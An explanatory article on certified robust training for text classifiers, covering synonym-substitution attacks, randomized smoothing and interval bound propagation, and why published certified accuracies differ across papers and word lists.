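# Certified robust training for text classifiers: unifying the methods and regularising each module

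## What a robustness certificate is and how a model is trained to earn one

Certified robust training is a family of machine-learning methods for building classifiers whose predictions come with a certificate. The certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a specified range can alter the prediction. In some methods the guarantee holds only with a stated high probability. Researchers developed the idea mainly on images, where the changes are slight alterations to the pixels. In text, the changes usually replace words with synonyms, and the usual task is classification, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative or news items by subject.

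Replacing a few words with synonyms can change a text classifier's label. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) includes a favourable film review that a sentiment classifier labelled positive with 71.06% confidence. Five swaps, including "overdue" for "belated" and "felicitations" for "congratulations", changed the label to negative with 50.75% confidence, though no human reader would take the new version for a complaint. The classifier's confidence in the original label was fairly low, but another review in the paper went from 93% positive to 58.14% negative after nine similar swaps.

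A program that searches for such swaps is an attack, and the obvious way to test a defence is to run an attack and count the correct predictions that survive. This measures empirical robustness, and the result depends on how good the search was. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a classifier whose accuracy fell from 76.8% to 27.6% under an established attack called BAE. The paper's own attack, which evolves a population of 60 rewritten texts and favours those that bring the model closest to an error, reduced accuracy to 5.8%. Some of the difference arises because the new attack changes almost twice as many words, but testing with BAE alone would still have made the model look much more robust than it was.

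*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) calls a classifier empirically robust on an input if it predicts correctly on the altered versions that some attack has produced, and certifiably robust if theory guarantees a correct prediction on every altered version. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a single counterexample inside the agreed range refutes a certificate, whereas an empirical score already allows for some failures, so one more does not refute it.

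The share of test inputs with a correct, certified prediction is therefore a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any attack within the range. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) attacked an ordinary classifier built on BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, and its accuracy on film reviews fell from 91% to 20.1%. Their certified version had a lower bound of 87.35%. Zhao and colleagues compared the lower bound for their method, CISS, with its accuracy under a real attack. The bound was 76.45% on film reviews and the accuracy under attack was 78.29%, while an undefended BERT dropped to 5.68%.

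### The model and the changes allowed to it

*UniT* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2023) divides a text classifier into three modules. The embedding module turns each word into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the version of BERT the paper uses. The feature extractor combines the word vectors into one vector for the whole text. The classifier head, a single layer, converts that vector into one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A sentence of 20 words enters the feature extractor as 15,360 numbers and leaves it as 768, which the head reduces to two scores if the choice is between positive and negative. The prediction margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means the prediction is correct.

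The range of permitted changes needs an equally exact description. For each word w, the substitution set S(w) lists the words that may replace it, the word itself included; researchers mostly fill these sets with close neighbours in a space of word vectors. For a text X = [w₁, …, wₙ], the allowed set A(X) contains every text that takes one word from each substitution set:

A(X) = { [w′₁, …, w′ₙ] : w′ᵢ ∈ S(wᵢ) for every i }

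If S(wᵢ) has mᵢ members, A(X) has m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ members. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. Classifying them all at a thousand per second would take about 3,000 years. Film reviews are much longer than 20 words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ versions per review in the IMDB collection and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

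Nobody can certify a prediction by trying every allowed version of a text, so Jia and colleagues bound the worst case instead. They construct a set of outcomes that is easy to compute and certain to include everything the allowed texts could produce. If even the worst outcome in this set is a correct prediction, the model classifies every allowed text correctly. But the set may also contain outcomes that no actual text produces, so a failed test doesn't show whether a harmful substitution exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe methods of this kind as conservative. Exact methods, which always give a definite answer, had at that time been scaled only to networks of about 100,000 activations.

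A certificate also covers only A(X). Bouri and Saoud list 9.5% accuracy for SAFER on film reviews under the TextFooler attack, far below the minimum of 87.35% that *SAFER* gives for reviews from the same collection. Both figures can be right only if the attack used words outside the certified substitution sets or the two evaluations used differently built models. The first explanation is plausible, because Bouri and Saoud ran TextFooler with its default settings for choosing words. They also criticise certified defences in general because an attacker has no reason to keep to the defender's list of synonyms.

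### Three measures of success

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly. The certification ratio is the share of those correct predictions that also receive a certificate. Certified robust accuracy, or CRA, is the product of the two. On a large collection of restaurant reviews from Yelp, for example, Ye, Yin and colleagues, in *UniT*, report a natural accuracy of 93.86% and a certification ratio of 97.21%, which gives

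0.9386 × 0.9721 = 0.9124, a CRA of 91.24%.

Out of 1,000 reviews, the model gets about 939 right, and about 912 of these carry a certificate.

Either factor is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is perfectly robust, since no substitution changes its answer. On a test set with equal numbers of both classes, it has a certification ratio of 100% and a natural accuracy of 50%. Ordinary training tends to produce the opposite fault, a classifier with high accuracy but few certifiable predictions. Both faults lower CRA, which is why most comparisons in the field use it.

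### The base model and the smoothed model

For networks the size of BERT, certificates usually concern something slightly different from the network itself. The trained network is the base model, f. From it one builds a smoothed model, g, by making many randomly perturbed copies of an input, running f on each and returning the class that comes up most often. With Gaussian noise, the familiar bell-curve kind, the definition is

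g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and I is the identity matrix, so the noise is equally strong in every direction and independent across coordinates. The construction also works with other kinds of randomness. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models by masking words at random and filling the gaps with words of similar meaning.

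Voting helps because a small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap almost entirely, so the vote shares cannot change much. The base model may well misclassify a single point, but that point has almost no effect on the vote.

None of this makes the vote correct, so the model must also be trained to classify noisy copies. In a space of many dimensions, as Cohen and colleagues point out, Gaussian noise places almost every copy well away from the original. The copies are therefore unlike the examples in a clean training set. The remedy is to add the same noise during training and keep the correct labels. Nearly all smoothing methods for text do something like this, but they differ in where they add the randomness. Word-space training, which *UniT* labels Type I, randomly replaces words with synonyms. Latent-space training,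 or Type II, adds Gaussian noise to continuous vectors inside the model. Both train mainly with the cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the true class.

### How far a Gaussian certificate reaches

Cohen and colleagues proved the guarantee for images on which latent-space methods for text still rely. Suppose that f gives the class c_A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and that p is greater than ½. Then g gives c_A on x + δ as well, for every shift δ whose length is less than the certified radius

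R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. The theorem holds regardless of how f works internally, so it applies to a network of any design or size. A fuller version uses a separate upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up class and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to the shorter formula when q = 1 − p.

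The proof looks for the least favourable base model. Fix a shift δ, and consider all classifiers that give c_A on at least a share p of the noisy copies of x. Which of them gives c_A least often on the noisy copies of x + δ? An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that it is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. On the side where x lies it answers c_A, on the far side it gives another class, and the boundary stands at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Shifting the cloud towards the boundary by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, leaves c_A with a vote share of

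Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

With the least favourable classifier, c_A's vote share exceeds ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). If c_A wins the vote with that classifier, it also wins with the actual network. The vote share alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the least favourable classifier, which has a flat boundary, gives a different answer just past R.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then R = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. A shift of length 1.0 cuts the vote for c_A to 63% at worst, so the prediction does not change, but a shift of length 1.2 could cut it to 47%, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

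For a fixed p, R grows in proportion to σ, but stronger noise also hides more of the input and so lowers p. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy was 67%. For a radius of 3.0 they needed σ = 1.0, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44% and the certified share to 12%.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. It first uses a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in the ImageNet experiments, to guess the winning class. It then uses a fresh batch of 100,000 copies to compute a lower confidence bound on how often that class wins, and this bound replaces p in the formula. If the bound is ½ or less, the procedure abstains. The experimenter chooses the permitted chance of error α, commonly 0.001, which corresponds to a certificate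 "at 99.9% confidence".

Sampling also puts a ceiling on R that has nothing to do with how robust the model is. Suppose that all n copies receive the same class. The true probability might still be a little below 1, and the best available lower bound is α^(1/n). The largest radius anyone can certify is therefore

R_max = σ Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) ).

*UniT* uses n = 9,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, citing limited computing power. Then α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/9000) ≈ 0.99923, and R_max ≈ 3.17σ. Zhao and colleagues drew 30,000 samples, which raises R_max to about 3.50σ. Raising it to 4σ would take about 218,000 samples, roughly 24 times as many as *UniT* uses, for a radius about a quarter larger.

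The theorem covers distances between vectors, but the attacker changes words. A Gaussian certificate for text therefore also needs the substitution radius R̂, which is the greatest distance that allowed substitutions can move the text's vector, or an upper bound on that distance. The prediction is certified when R̂ is smaller than R. With 9,000 samples, R cannot exceed 3.17σ, so a text whose R̂ is above that limit gets no certificate even if the model classifies every noisy copy correctly.

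### What held the field back in text

The conclusion of *UniT* attributes the limited development of certified robust training for text to "the lack of a unified framework and modular regularization".

The complaint about frameworks is that word-space and latent-space training were developed with separate model structures. In word space, SAFER perturbs the words and certifies a text when the smoothed model's prediction margin exceeds a threshold that depends on the substitution sets. In latent space, CISS perturbs vectors further inside the model, and to find R̂ it needs an extra component that carries upper and lower bounds through several layers. An improved component for one design may therefore not fit the other. Their scores are not directly comparable either, because *UniT* keeps the usual evaluation settings for each. In word space it uses 5,000 perturbed copies at 99% confidence on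 a sample of test texts, and in latent space it uses 9,000 copies at 99.9% on the whole test set. *UniT* proposes a unified framework, meaning one model structure that can train in either way, which applies both kinds of perturbation to the word embeddings. This would remove the structural split, though the two certification rules would remain distinct.

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to favour models with some desired property, and modular regularisation adds a separate penalty for each module. A substitution can flip a prediction because the feature extractor lets the text's vector move a long way, or because the classifier head leaves so thin a margin that a short movement is enough. Cross-entropy depends only on the final scores, so it does not distinguish between these faults. It does discourage both indirectly, since either will eventually produce a wrong answer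 on some perturbed copy. *UniT* argues that this indirect effect is not enough.

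## Why text is harder to certify than images

A certificate for an image covers a ball around it, which contains every image within a chosen distance. The researcher defines the ball by choosing a radius ε and a norm, which is a way of measuring the distance between two images. One common choice is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the image. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph may change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The norm and radius fully define the allowed changes, so another laboratory can reproduce them from one line of a paper.

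Text has no equally natural ball. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that every point in the space of images is an image, but sentences form a discrete set. A network can turn a sentence into a vector, yet most of the vectors around it correspond to no sentence, a problem they call the embedding gap. Proving that a network gives the same answer throughout a small ball around a sentence's vector may therefore establish very little, because the ball may contain hardly any other sentences. A larger ball contains more, but the proof fails more often. In their experiments, regions drawn around actual rephrasings did better than balls on both counts, though such regions depend on good rephrasings. When they asked a language model to reword a message asking whether the user was talking to a human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with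 someone?", which is a different question.

Word-substitution methods change the words themselves, so the allowed set contains only texts that a person could type. But someone must decide which words may replace which others.

### Length and scale

CIFAR-10 photographs all have the same number of pixels, but texts vary in length, and each extra word gives an attacker another word to replace. If the word vectors are concatenated, as they are at the input of *UniT*'s feature extractor, and each word can move by at most d, then n words can move the whole text by up to d√n. A 200-word review therefore has a substitution radius about 3.2 times that of a 20-word sentence. With 9,000 samples, however, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.17σ for a text of any length.

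Jia and colleagues give some indirect evidence of the effect of length. They attacked simple models that average or add up word vectors. After ordinary training, accuracy under attack was 9.6% on IMDB film reviews, which can run to hundreds of words, and 40.5% on SNLI, where the model judges whether the first sentence of a pair supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. The two tasks differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap.

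A subtler difficulty is that a text model learns its own word vectors, so their scale isn't fixed in advance as the scale of pixel values is. Halving every word vector and doubling the weights of the next layer leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but halves the substitution radius. A radius of 0.5, which has a fixed meaning for images, can therefore be interpreted for text only by comparing it with the distances between the model's word vectors.

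When Zhao and colleagues raised the noise level σ in CISS from 0.5 to 4, certified accuracy on Yelp restaurant reviews changed by no more than 0.33 percentage points, because the trained encoder adapted its vectors to the noise. But in Cohen and colleagues' experiments on photographs, stronger noise considerably reduced accuracy.

This freedom is awkward but also useful, since a model may legitimately learn to place synonyms close together. Jia and colleagues measured the size of the box that encloses the vectors of a word and its substitutes, relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary. Certified training made the box smaller than it was with the original pre-trained vectors for 78.2% of the words that had substitutes, compared with 54.5% for ordinary training. Because the scale is not fixed, papers on text usually report the share of inputs certified against a whole substitution set,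 while papers on images report the share certified at a stated radius.

### How researchers build a substitution set

The usual starting point is GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur near one another in a large body of text. The vectors for "good" and "bad" are close together because people use the two words in similar sentences. Counter-fitting corrects this by moving known synonyms closer together and known antonyms farther apart.

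The next choice is how similar a word must be to count as a substitute. In *SAFER*, Ye and colleagues accept every word whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.8. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. Jia and colleagues take the eight nearest neighbours within a maximum distance, which gives at most nine choices per word, including the word itself. Neither list necessarily contains the other, because a word in a crowded part of the space can have more than eight neighbours above 0.8, while a word in a sparse part can have eight neighbours within the maximum distance that all fall below 0.8.

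Jia and colleagues also use a language model to filter out substitutes that don't fit the sentence. The model computes the probability of the text from six words before the substitution to six words after it. They disallow a swap if it lowers the logarithm of that probability by more than 5, which is a factor of about 150 with natural logarithms. They apply the filter only in testing and train the classifier against all the neighbours, so that it doesn't overfit to one language model.

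They compute every list from the original text and allow each word to change only once. The earlier attack they adapted recomputed the neighbours after each swap, so a word could drift a long way through several small changes. When they linked every word to its neighbours, those neighbours to their own neighbours, and so on, 19,122 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This rules out the simplest defence, giving all linked words the same vector, because the model could not then tell praise from complaint.

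At the other extreme, 24,389 words had no neighbours. An attacker who keeps to the list cannot replace them, so a model can gain certificates by relying on them. Jia and colleagues recognised this problem for words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary, which never have substitutes, and deleted those words from the reviews before classification. They kept the words inside the vocabulary that lack neighbours, so some certified accuracy may come from gaps in the list, though they did not measure how much.

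### Whether the substitutes keep the meaning

*UniT* prints a film review from its word-space tests and a perturbed copy that differs in 23 words. The substitution sets for this English classifier include French and German words, so "night" becomes "nuit", "our" becomes "unser" and "before" becomes "avant". Other substitutions are English but break the grammar or alter the facts. For example, the sold-out theatre becomes "sale out", and the women in tears become "many daughter in tears".

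A patient reader can still tell that the reviewer liked the film, because the copy keeps the words "great" and "professionalism". The copy is therefore acceptable if only the sentiment has to stay the same, but it isn't a realistic attack, because anyone would notice something wrong. Certified training must still make the model give the same answer for texts like this one, which can reduce accuracy on normal writing.

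The table in *UniT* also labels this plainly favourable review "Negative", which is either a slip in the table or a wrong label in the data. If the data are wrong, the evaluation would count "negative" as correct, and a certificate would guarantee a mistake on every allowed version of the review.

Jia and colleagues also print reviews altered with the language-model filter in place. These read better, but some of the swaps change the meaning. The "worst" writing of the year becomes the "toughest", "bad" becomes "wicked", and a film "marred" by its songs is now "tempered" by them. The filter tests how likely a word is in its context, so it can let through a likely word that reverses the reviewer's judgement.

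The main evidence that such swaps are harmless comes from the earlier attack, where human judges found that the altered texts were similar to the originals and still matched their labels. This is reassuring about the texts the judges read, but it is weaker support for a certificate, which covers all combinations of swaps, including those that change nearly every word. Whether a swap is harmless also depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues note that replacing "good" with "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another, although both words are praise in a film review.

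A synonym list can also be too short. The very low accuracy that Bouri and Saoud recorded for SAFER under TextFooler probably came from swaps outside the certified sets. A longer list would cover more of these swaps, but it would also bring in more words like "unser" and "wicked", and the published work has no agreed rule for how long the list should be.

### The same method on different word lists

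The choice of list can change a method's score more than most improvements in method do. The table gives published certified accuracies for two methods. SAFER certifies BERT by random word replacement. The other method trains a convolutional network (CNN), a much smaller model, with interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits for every activation, layer by layer. Its certificates don't use sampling, so they have no confidence level.

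| Method | Data | Certified accuracy | Reported by | Substitution set | Test texts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER, BERT | IMDB | 87.35% | Ye and colleagues, *SAFER* | cosine similarity of 0.8 or more | 1,250 | 99% |
| SAFER, BERT | IMDB | 85.36% | Ye and colleagues, *UniT* | construction not described | a sample, probably 1,250 | 99% |
| SAFER, BERT | IMDB | 69.20% | Zhao and colleagues | Jia's eight neighbours, no filter | probably all 25,000 | 99.9% |
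| SAFER, BERT | Yelp | 97.19% | Ye and colleagues, *UniT* | construction not described | a sample | 99% |
| SAFER, BERT | Yelp | 80.63% | Zhao and colleagues | Jia's eight neighbours, no filter | probably all 126,670 | 99.9% |
| Intervals, CNN | IMDB | 79.74% | Ye and colleagues, *SAFER* | cosine similarity of 0.8 or more | 1,250 | exact |
| Intervals, CNN | IMDB | 74.2% | Jia and colleagues | eight neighbours, with filter | 1,000 | exact |
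| Intervals, CNN | IMDB | 68.60% | Zhao and colleagues | Jia's eight neighbours, no filter | probably all 25,000 | exact |

The numbers of test texts marked "probably" are inferences. The larger numbers are based on *UniT*'s description of the CISS procedure as covering the whole test set. For its own word-space tests, *UniT* mentions a sample but doesn't give its size. All four IMDB scores in its main comparison are exact multiples of 0.08%, or one text in 1,250, which suggests a sample of that size.

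A sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance alone could produce the gap between 87.35% and 85.36%. Small discrepancies also appear within a single paper. *UniT* lists a certified robust accuracy of 89.04% on IMDB and a natural accuracy of 87.87%, although certified accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy for the same model on the same texts. The two figures must come from different samples or different models, perhaps the smoothed model and the base model.

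Chance cannot explain a drop from 87.35% to 69.20%, and the confidence level explains little of it. SAFER estimates the margin between the top two classes' vote shares and subtracts an allowance for sampling error. With 5,000 copies and two classes, the allowance is 0.046 at 99% confidence and 0.055 at 99.9%. Only texts whose margin falls in that narrow band would lose their certificates.

The interval-trained CNN is a cleaner test because confidence plays no part in its score. Its score is also 11 points lower in Zhao and colleagues' comparison than in the *SAFER* paper. Jia and colleagues report a figure in between, using the same table of neighbours as Zhao and colleagues but with the filter on. The filter may therefore account for about half of the 11 points, and the difference between the two word lists for the rest. That split is somewhat uncertain because the figures come from separate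 training runs and test samples. Zhao and colleagues describe the table they used as more complicated than the one in *SAFER*.

The longer list especially hurts SAFER, which draws its random replacements from chains of synonyms. Zhao and colleagues explain that, on Jia's table, these chains connect many unrelated words. In their trade-off curves, SAFER's accuracy on unperturbed text falls from 96% to 82% as the noise increases. They report certified scores of 69.20% and 80.63% for SAFER, but these are in some doubt because they give exactly the same figures for its accuracy under a real attack. The certified and attack figures can both be right only if the attack succeeded on every correct prediction that lacked a certificate.

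On Yelp, the gap between the two papers is 16.6 points. A different word list is again the most likely cause, but *UniT* does not describe its list well enough to confirm this. By comparison, the score for CISS on Yelp fell only from 90.58% in its own paper to 88.60% when *UniT* reran it with fewer noise samples.

The word list can change which method scores higher. With the lists in *SAFER*, SAFER on BERT beats the interval-trained CNN by 7.6 points on IMDB. With Jia's table and no filter, its lead on IMDB shrinks to 0.6 points, and on Yelp the CNN leads, 83.81% to 80.63%. A claim that one method is more robust than another therefore needs to include the word list used.

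### Image benchmarks and their own divisions

Research on images avoids this problem because most papers use the same few datasets and radii, but their comparisons can still be unfair. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) found that papers often copied rivals' scores although the verifiers and computing budgets differed, and that they left methods poorly tuned. Several implementations also mishandled batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from each batch of examples. Mao and colleagues put six certified training methods into one code base, with the same network and verifier, and tuned them all systematically.

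With equal tuning, almost every method improved, and some of the apparent progress disappeared. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at an L∞ radius of 0.3, the published error of plain interval training was 8.15% higher than that of the best newer methods. After equal tuning, it was 2.48% higher. In absolute terms, the newer methods' lead in certified accuracy shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points.

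Other advances mostly remained after retuning. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP, which mixes interval training with training on attacks, led plain interval training by 10.4 points in the published figures and by 8.4 after retuning. The largest change to any certified score in the benchmark was 4.2 points, far less than the gaps of 11 to 18 points between papers on text. Poor tuning of rival methods may well contribute to the text gaps too, but the image results suggest it would not be enough to explain them.

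The benchmark covers only exact certificates for L∞ changes. Mao and colleagues suspect that comparisons of randomised smoothing methods are similarly unfair, since networks, training procedures and noise all vary between papers. Nearly all certificates for BERT-sized text models depend on smoothing. Casadio and colleagues surveyed the text methods, found permitted error probabilities from 0.001 to 0.05, and concluded that the area "remains fragmented".

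Image certificates also differ in the type of change they cover. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained one CIFAR-10 model for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 and another for L2 changes (measured by Euclidean length) of up to 0.5. They then tested each model against both types and against L1 changes, which are measured by the total size of all the alterations. The last column gives the share of images certified against all three types at once.

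| Training | Natural accuracy | Certified, L∞ | Certified, L2 | Certified, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| Several norms, by fine-tuning | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 29.3% |

Neither certificate implies the other, because each limit allows changes that the other forbids. If all 3,072 numbers in an image move by the L∞ limit of 8/255, the Euclidean change is 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. The L2 limit allows a single number to move by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit.

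For the last row, Jiang and colleagues briefly trained the L∞ model further, using the larger of the L∞ and L2 losses for each image. They added a penalty that keeps the two sets of bounds similar on images the model could already certify. Coverage of all three kinds of change rose from 3.5% to 29.3%, while natural accuracy fell by 11.6 points.

The difference between images and text is one of degree. For images, a certificate for a radius of 0.5 also covers a radius of 0.25 in the same norm, so researchers can compare models trained for different radii. Certificates in different norms lack this ordering. Text certificates rarely have it, because two word lists built by different rules usually overlap without either containing the other, so researchers have to certify a model again for each new list.

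Jiang and colleagues also tried their method on BERT, using short film-review sentences. They considered full certification infeasible for a model of that size, so they measured accuracy under two attacks instead. Training for several norms rather than L∞ alone raised accuracy from 16.8% to 28.4% under one attack and from 9.4% to 17.6% under the other.

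## Carrying intervals through a text model

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes limits on each activation that hold for every allowed version of a text, so it can check all the versions in one pass through the network. Researchers first used the technique on images. Jia and colleagues adapted it to text, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

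### From a word list to a bound on the margin

The first step turns each substitution set into a box. If φ(w) is the vector of word w, the limits for its coordinate j are the smallest and largest values found among the substitutes:

ℓⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(wᵢ).

Each word in the text has its own box. Together the boxes contain every combination of substitutions, so a review with 10³¹ possible versions takes no more computation than one with ten.

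The next step carries the boxes through the layers. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant vector b. It is easiest to describe a box by its centre μ = (u + ℓ)/2 and its half-width r = (u − ℓ)/2. The layer then gives

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The signs drop out because, in the worst case, each input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the result furthest. A monotone activation function never falls as its input rises, so the rule is simply to apply it to both limits. ReLU, for example, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

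The model's final output is an interval for each class's score. The worst-case margin is at least the lower limit for the true class minus the highest upper limit for any other class. If this difference is positive, the text is certified.

A small invented network shows the arithmetic. The text is the single word "good", which has the vector (2, 1). Its substitutes are "nice" at (3, 2) and "fine" at (1, 0). The first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and ReLU turns these into h₁ and h₂. The second layer computes a positive score of 2h₁ + h₂ and a negative score of h₁ + h₂.

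| Stage | Quantity | Actual values | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vector | x₁ | 1 to 3 | [1, 3] |
| Word vector | x₂ | 0 to 2 | [0, 2] |
| First layer | x₁ − x₂ | always 1 | [−1, 3] |
| First layer | x₁ + x₂ | 1 to 5 | [1, 5] |
| After ReLU | h₁ | always 1 | [0, 3] |
| After ReLU | h₂ | 1 to 5 | [1, 5] |
| Second layer | positive score | 3 to 7 | [1, 11] |
| Second layer | negative score | 2 to 6 | [1, 8] |

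For the positive score, h₁ has centre 1.5 and half-width 1.5, and h₂ has centre 3 and half-width 2. The new centre is 2 × 1.5 + 3 = 6 and the new half-width is 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5. The intervals are 2 wide at the input, 4 wide after the first layer and up to 10 wide at the output. The lower bound on the margin is 1 − 8 = −7, so IBP gives no certificate, even though the real margin is 1 for all three words and the network classifies them all correctly.

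Most of the looseness comes from the last step, which treats the two scores as independent. The bound sets h₁ to 0 in the positive score and 3 in the negative one, and h₂ to 1 and 5, although each has only one value for any given word. Subtracting the scores before computing limits would cancel h₂ and raise the bound from −7 to 0. That is still not enough, because the first layer's limits are also loose. The two coordinates rise together from word to word, but the box also contains the corner (1, 2), where no word lies and x₁ − x₂ is −1. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes the general problem, in which interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between inputs and each layer starts from limits that are already too wide.

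### Training a network to suit its bounds

Since every rule above is differentiable almost everywhere, the bound can go into the training loss. Both 2019 papers mix two terms:

L = (1 − κ) L_ordinary + κ L_worst.

L_ordinary is the cross-entropy on the original text. L_worst is the cross-entropy when the true class's score is set to its lower limit and every other class's score to its upper limit. In the example, the ordinary loss is 0.31 and the worst-case loss is 7.00. With κ = 0.8, the value Jia and colleagues used for film reviews, the total is 5.66, of which the worst-case term contributes 5.60.

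Training can lower this total by moving the synonyms' vectors closer together. If the input box keeps its centre at (2, 1) but has half-width r in both directions, the bound on the margin is 1 − 10r for r up to 0.5. Shrinking r from 1 to 0.05 would give a bound of 0.5 and so a certificate. Training can also reduce weights that widen the scores without helping to separate them, such as the weights on h₂, or push a ReLU's whole input interval below zero, where the output is exactly 0 and has no width. The bounding rules stay the same, but they lose less precision on the new network.

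Jia and colleagues found that the network needs a trainable layer between the word vectors and the boxes to make these changes. They put this layer on top of fixed GloVe vectors and drew the boxes around its outputs, which let them certify 72.5% of development reviews with a CNN. When they used the GloVe vectors directly, or drew the boxes before the extra layer, they could certify no more than 52.2%. Later methods also penalise the size of the boxes in the embedding module.

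Training is difficult if it minimises the full worst-case loss from the start. Jia and colleagues therefore began with boxes shrunk to a point and grew them to full size over the first 20 to 50 passes through the data. Starting with full-size boxes lowered certified accuracy by about 5 points for the CNN and about 22 points for a simpler model that averages word vectors. Huang and colleagues instead gradually raised the weight on the worst-case term from 0 to 0.75.

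### The two experiments of 2019

Jia and colleagues trained three models on IMDB film reviews: one that averages word vectors, a CNN, and an LSTM, which reads the text word by word and carries a hidden state forward. On SNLI's sentence pairs, they trained one model that adds up word vectors and another that uses attention to compare the words of the two sentences. Their attack was a genetic search that ran for 40 rounds with a population of 60 altered texts. True robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

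| Model | Data | Ordinary training: under attack | Ordinary: certified | IBP training: under attack | IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vectors | IMDB | 9.6% | 0.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CNN | IMDB | 7.9% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 6.9% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Summed vectors | SNLI | 40.5% | 2.3% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Attention | SNLI | 40.3% | 1.4% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

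After IBP training, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are never more than 2.3 points apart, so the bounds are nearly tight on these models. Certifying 1,000 reviews with the CNN took 5 seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours. Adding four randomly altered copies of each training text was a much weaker defence on IMDB, where the CNN reached 35.2% under attack. On SNLI's short sentences, it worked almost as well as IBP training against the attack, with the attention model reaching 70.8%, but IBP could certify only 1.4% for the model trained on altered copies.

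Robust training lowered the CNN's natural accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. The robust CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest better optimisation or tighter bounds as remedies.

Huang and colleagues studied a more limited attacker, who may change at most δ words or characters. They used a simplex because a box around the whole text wastefully allows every word to change at once. For a single change, the simplex is the smallest convex region that contains the vectors of the original text and all versions with one change. For δ changes, they stretched this region away from the original by a factor of δ. When δ = 2, for example, two changes that move the text by d₁ and d₂ move it by d₁ + d₂ in total, which is the midpoint between 2d₁ and 2d₂, so the stretched region contains the result. They then passed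 each corner of the simplex through the first layer, took the lowest and highest values, and continued with ordinary intervals.

They trained shallow CNNs on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on AG News, a set of news items sorted by subject. The allowed changes were synonym swaps or typos that replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key. So few changes were allowed that they could often test every altered version of a text and compute the exact robust accuracy.

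For up to three typing errors on SST, a CNN trained on attacked examples had 74.9% accuracy under the same attack, but only 25.8% when every version of each sentence was tested. The IBP-trained CNN scored 73.1% on both tests, with a natural accuracy of 74.2%. The gap between the two training methods was much smaller for synonym swaps. Exact robust accuracy was 76.5% with IBP and 74.6% with training on attacks, but the IBP model's natural accuracy was 3.3 points lower. A sentence had at most 5,136 versions with three synonym swaps, compared with 1.4 million with three typing errors, so a synonym attack was less likely to miss the worst case.

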